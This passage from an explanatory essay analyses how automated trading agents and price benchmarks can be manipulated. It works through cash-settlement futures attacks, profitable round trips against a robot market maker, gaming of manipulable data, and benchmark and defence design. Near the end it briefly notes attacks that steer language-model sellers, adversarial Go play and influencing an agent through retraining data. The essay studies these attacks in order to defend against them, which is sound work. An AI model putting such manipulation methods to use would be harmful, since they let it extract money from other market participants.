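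The position can be far larger than the market that sets the number. In Zhang's example, about 1.4 million units of natural gas trade each week in the deals behind a Houston price benchmark. For many delivery months, the outstanding futures tied to that benchmark cover more than 75 million units. A trader with 1% of those futures has a position more than half the size of a week's trading.

### Cash settlement

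Kumar and Seppi (1990) modelled this kind of attack in *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"*. A cash-settled future pays the difference between an agreed price and the market price on a set date, so nobody delivers the asset. In their model, a trader with no special information about the asset buys futures, then buys the asset to push up the price that settles them. Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma (2014), in *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry*, quote Kumar and Seppi's explanation that cash settlement acts as "an infinitely liquid market". The trader collects the higher price on every future without having to sell them, which would push the price back down.

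A simplified calculation shows when this works. Suppose the trader holds *N* futures, each on one share, and buys *n* shares. Each share bought raises the price by *λ*, the trader pays the final price for all of them, and the price returns to normal before the trader resells. The profit is

$$\lambda n N - \lambda n^2 = \lambda n (N - n)$$

The trader makes a net profit whenever the futures position is larger than the share position, the same condition that Kumar and Seppi give. With 10,000 futures and a *λ* of $0.0001, buying 5,000 shares raises the price by 50 cents. The trader gains $5,000 on the futures and loses $2,500 on the shares.

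Profit is highest at *n* = *N*/2, where it equals *λN*²/4. Halving the number of futures a trader may hold therefore cuts the maximum profit by three quarters, which is a strong argument for position limits. Profit is also higher where trades move the price more. This fits the evidence from Polymarket, where Dai and colleagues found that 56% of the rounds they labelled as manipulated fell in the overnight hours, compared with 40% of other rounds. The weekend shares were 44% and 27%.

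The calculation leaves out other people's reactions. Kumar and Seppi found that manipulators' profits fall to zero as their number grows, although the manipulation still affects how easily others can trade. In Dai and colleagues' model, even a lone manipulator has a reason to hold back, because each push has less effect when pushes are frequent.

An attacker may also be able to avoid most of the cost. Agarwalla and colleagues describe an alleged manipulation in India on 27 September 2012, when a share rose from 69 to 88 rupees in the last ten minutes before its futures settled. A group of linked accounts held futures on 7.2 million shares. The settlement price, a volume-weighted average over the last half hour, was about 7 rupees higher than it would otherwise have been, which was worth about 50 million rupees to the group.

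But more than 7.2 million shares changed hands in the last three minutes, at an average of 14.5 rupees above the earlier price. Buying that many from strangers would have lost the group over 100 million rupees. India's securities regulator found evidence that most of the trading took place between the linked accounts, so one account's loss was another's gain. (The regulator later lifted its interim restrictions on the group, and its investigation was still open when Agarwalla and colleagues wrote.)

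### When buying and selling back makes money

The Norwegians moved the price and cashed out with the same robot. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, explain when a trader can do this. Their trader knows nothing special about the asset but knows how trades move its price. They separate two effects of a trade of size *q*, where a sale counts as negative:

- *U*(*q*) is the lasting change in the quoted price.
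- *P*(*q*) is the difference between the quoted price before the trade and the price the trader gets. It includes the spread and any temporary effect.

They assume that the response to a trade stays the same over time, that the trader can trade any quantity, and that there are enough trading periods. News and other people's orders are random and average out to zero, and fixed costs don't grow too quickly with the number of trades. Under these assumptions, they prove that profitable round trips are possible unless *U*(*q*) is proportional to *q*. (A round trip is a series of purchases and sales that adds up to zero shares.)

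The proof constructs the profitable trades. If ten purchases of one share raise the price more than one purchase of ten does, the trader buys shares one at a time and sells them in tens. If the single purchase of ten raises the price more, the trader buys in tens and sells one at a time. The gain grows roughly with the square of the number of trades, so it eventually exceeds the fixed costs.

Timber Hill's robot was an extreme case, because every trade moved its quotes by the same amount, regardless of size. Suppose it buys at 99, sells at 100, and moves both prices by 1 after each trade. A trader who buys ten shares one at a time pays 1,045 and raises the robot's buying price to 109. Selling all ten in one trade then brings in 1,090, a profit of 45. With twenty shares the profit is 190, and with *m* shares it is *m*(*m* − 1)/2.

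A proportional response is not enough by itself. Huberman and Stanzl show that it rules out profitable round trips if purchases and sales have equal and opposite effects and, for a purchase,

$$P(q) \geq \frac{U(q)}{2}$$

In other words, the buyer must pay at least half of the lasting price rise that the purchase causes. A repaired robot with spread *s* that moves its quotes by *λ* per share has *P*(*q*) = *s*/2 and *U*(*q*) = *λq*, so the condition becomes *λq* ≤ *s* for every trade the robot accepts. This gives the earlier limit on trade size, *λQ* ≤ *s*.

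The response also has to stay reasonably stable over time. Huberman and Stanzl give an example in which each share traded moves the price by 1 in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. Starting from a price of 10, a trader buys five shares at 15 and five at 20, then sells all ten at 20, for a profit of 25. Cash settlement works similarly, because the trader's purchases move the price but the payout on the futures does not. Eisenberg's loans from Mango are also similar, since borrowing against the token did not lower its price as selling it would have.

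The theorem shows that a flawed rule is exploitable, but not how much the flaw will cost. The Norwegians could not trade unlimited amounts, because the robot offered limited quantities, other people could step in, and the exchange was monitoring trades.

It is also unclear how well the theorem describes whole markets. Huberman and Stanzl cite several studies that estimated price impacts not proportional to trade size. Taken literally, those estimates mean anyone could profit by trading back and forth. Otherwise, the estimates mix up temporary and lasting effects, or rest on the false assumption that the price response never changes.

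Later work suggests the same for effects that fade. *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* finds that only a linear response is safe from manipulation in a family of models where impact declines gradually. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) also identifies non-linearity as the main source of manipulation in the model it examines.

### The cost of a less sensitive agent

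An agent that reacts less to a number is harder to steer, but it also makes less use of honest information. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, calculate how far to go. A decision-maker wants to match a decision to some true quality *η*, such as how good a product is, but sees only a number *x* that people can inflate:

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here *β* is the weight the decision puts on *x*, *γ* is a person's ability or willingness to game it, and *m* is how easy gaming is in general. A higher weight attracts more gaming. Because people differ in *γ*, the decision-maker cannot subtract a fixed amount to correct for gaming.

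Suppose *η* and *γ* are unrelated, each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and *m* is 1. If the decision is *βx*, its average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term comes from ignoring honest information, and the second comes from gaming.

| How the decision-maker sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignores the number | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
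| Keeps adjusting until the weight fits the latest data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Expects no gaming | 1 | 1.00 |

Someone who expects no gaming does no better here than someone who ignores the number. Adjusting the weight on the number to fit new data helps a lot but still leaves it too high. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the decision uses the existing data but noticeably reduces gaming.

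Sticking to the lower weight is difficult. Once people respond to a weight of 0.59, the data they produce would justify 0.74, so the decision-maker is tempted to raise it again. An owner who regularly retrains an agent on recent data may make the same mistake. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition adds to the pressure on banks, because a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage. A trading firm that ignored useful order-book data would have a similar problem.

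In this example, committing in advance reduces the error by only about 9%. The benefit can be much larger if the people who game the most also tend to have the lowest quality. Frankel and Kartik think this is plausible for fake reviews, since a seller who buys them may also skimp on product quality. Their decision-maker cares only about accuracy, whereas the owner of a trading agent also cares about the size of the bets an attacker can provoke.

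Financial benchmarks, published prices used to settle other contracts, involve the same trade-off. Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, study an administrator who estimates an asset's fair value from trades, some made by people who profit if the estimate is wrong. Preventing all manipulation is usually impossible. Even when it is possible, it does not produce the most accurate benchmark, because the administrator would have to make poor use of honest trades. Duffie and Dworczak explained an early version of this work in the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014).

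They also found that the smallest trades should receive almost no weight, because distorting them is cheap. The World Economic Forum article cites a report of oil traders who offered a small amount at a loss to lower a published price, then bought shiploads at that price. Timber Hill's robot gave even tiny trades full weight.

In this design, the weight levels off for large trades, so a manipulator might gain influence by splitting one large trade into several smaller ones. According to the working-paper abstract of *Robust benchmark design*, if the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting, the best linear unbiased benchmark is a volume-weighted average. Splitting a trade into smaller ones at the same price does not change that average.

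The Indian settlement price was already a volume-weighted average, and the linked accounts could allegedly create volume at almost no cost. Agarwalla and colleagues suggest a simple average of the price at the end of each minute. The last three minutes are a tenth of the half hour, so a rise of 14.5 rupees in them would have added about 1.5 rupees to that average instead of 7. But a simple average gives a minute with ten shares traded as much weight as one with ten thousand, so it again becomes cheap to influence the price, this time with small trades.

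The best formula therefore depends on what the attacker has to pay for. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, compares the mean with the median. Suppose eleven prices all equal 100 and an attacker wants a benchmark of 101:

| What the attacker pays for | Cheapest way to move the mean | Cheapest way to move the median |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 per price altered | 1 (raise one price by 11) | 6 (raise six prices by 1) |
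| The square of each change | 11 (raise all eleven by 1) | 6 (raise six prices by 1) |

The median is harder to manipulate than the mean if the attacker pays for each price altered, but easier if large changes cost more than small ones. Hernando-Veciana finds that a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values, works best when both costs matter and all the honest prices are equal. A fake review with a score of 10 probably costs about as much to write as one with a score of 6, so the median was a sensible choice for Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent.

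### What each defence changes

| What changes | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's cost | Averaging prices, punishing spoofers | Longer pushes, or trades between linked accounts |
| The agent's sensitivity | Ignoring a price level, standardising formats, retraining | Loss of useful information, or new attacks |
| The permitted actions | Spending caps, price limits, fixed meeting slots | The attacker can still cause the worst permitted action |
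| The payment rule | Paying power plants the market rate, capping loans | Attackers can look for another flaw in the rule |

These categories overlap. Averaging Polymarket's settlement price over a minute made a successful push more expensive, but one could equally say it made the bet less sensitive to a brief push. Hiding the best prices in an order book also fits both categories.

Averaging has the best evidence from a real market, because the suspected manipulators' profits almost disappeared after the market adopted it. Retraining has a poor record against new attacks, as the Go experiments showed. It may look more effective than it is if researchers test a retrained agent only against the old attack.

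Limiting the permitted actions is the only one of these defences that can cap the loss when the designer doesn't know how the attacker will choose *y*. The cap has to cover repeated actions as well as single ones, because an agent that may spend $100 per trade can still lose $10,000 in a hundred trades. The designer must also know which actions are harmful. This is easy for a meeting scheduler that can only offer times and harder for an agent whose job is to buy and sell.

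Changing the payment rule reduces *G*, the attacker's gain. This suits cases like JPMorgan's, in which the software correctly followed a badly chosen objective. Position limits also reduce *G*, but Agarwalla and colleagues point out that a manipulator can evade them by spreading contracts across several accounts.

People have long disagreed about whether to prevent manipulation or punish it afterwards. Jerry Markham argues that manipulation is too hard to prove, so regulators must prevent it, while Craig Pirrong argues that catching and punishing offenders is more efficient. Agarwalla and colleagues, who cite both, side with Pirrong because any fixed formula may be vulnerable to a cleverer version of the same scheme. The Oslo case gives each side some support, because the exchange's surveillance caught the traders but only the owner's repair stopped the method from working.

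### Cases that fit the account badly

JPMorgan's scheme fits the profit condition only loosely, because changing a bid costs nothing. The costs came later, when the software accepted the bid and the plants had to run. Making the software less sensitive to bids would also have been a strange remedy, since it was built to find the cheapest ones.

The experiment with language-model sellers is a worse fit because *y* has to represent the exact text the model receives, not just the value. The attacking firm often lost money too, so the experiment shows that an attacker can influence such an agent, but not that anyone has a reason to do it.

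The KataGo case fits the account of reachable actions well, but neither player had money at stake. The account does not cover subliminal learning, because training on another model's numbers changes *π* itself. Frequent retraining raises a similar problem, since an attacker may be able to influence both the current input and the rule the agent will use after the next retraining.

The profit condition is also a poor measure of the total harm. In one simulated market, the spoofer received only 3% of what the misled traders lost, and the rest went to bystanders.

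An agent's owner may lose nothing when the agent is manipulated. Agarwalla and colleagues describe programs that sell shares at whatever the market price is during the half hour that determines a future's settlement price. The owner has already sold futures on the same shares, so the futures offset any gain or loss from a distorted share price, as long as the program's average selling price matches the settlement price. A manipulator can push the price up and sell to programs that are buying in the same way. The owners of those programs have no reason to make them more careful, even though the programs help the manipulator profit at someone else's expense.
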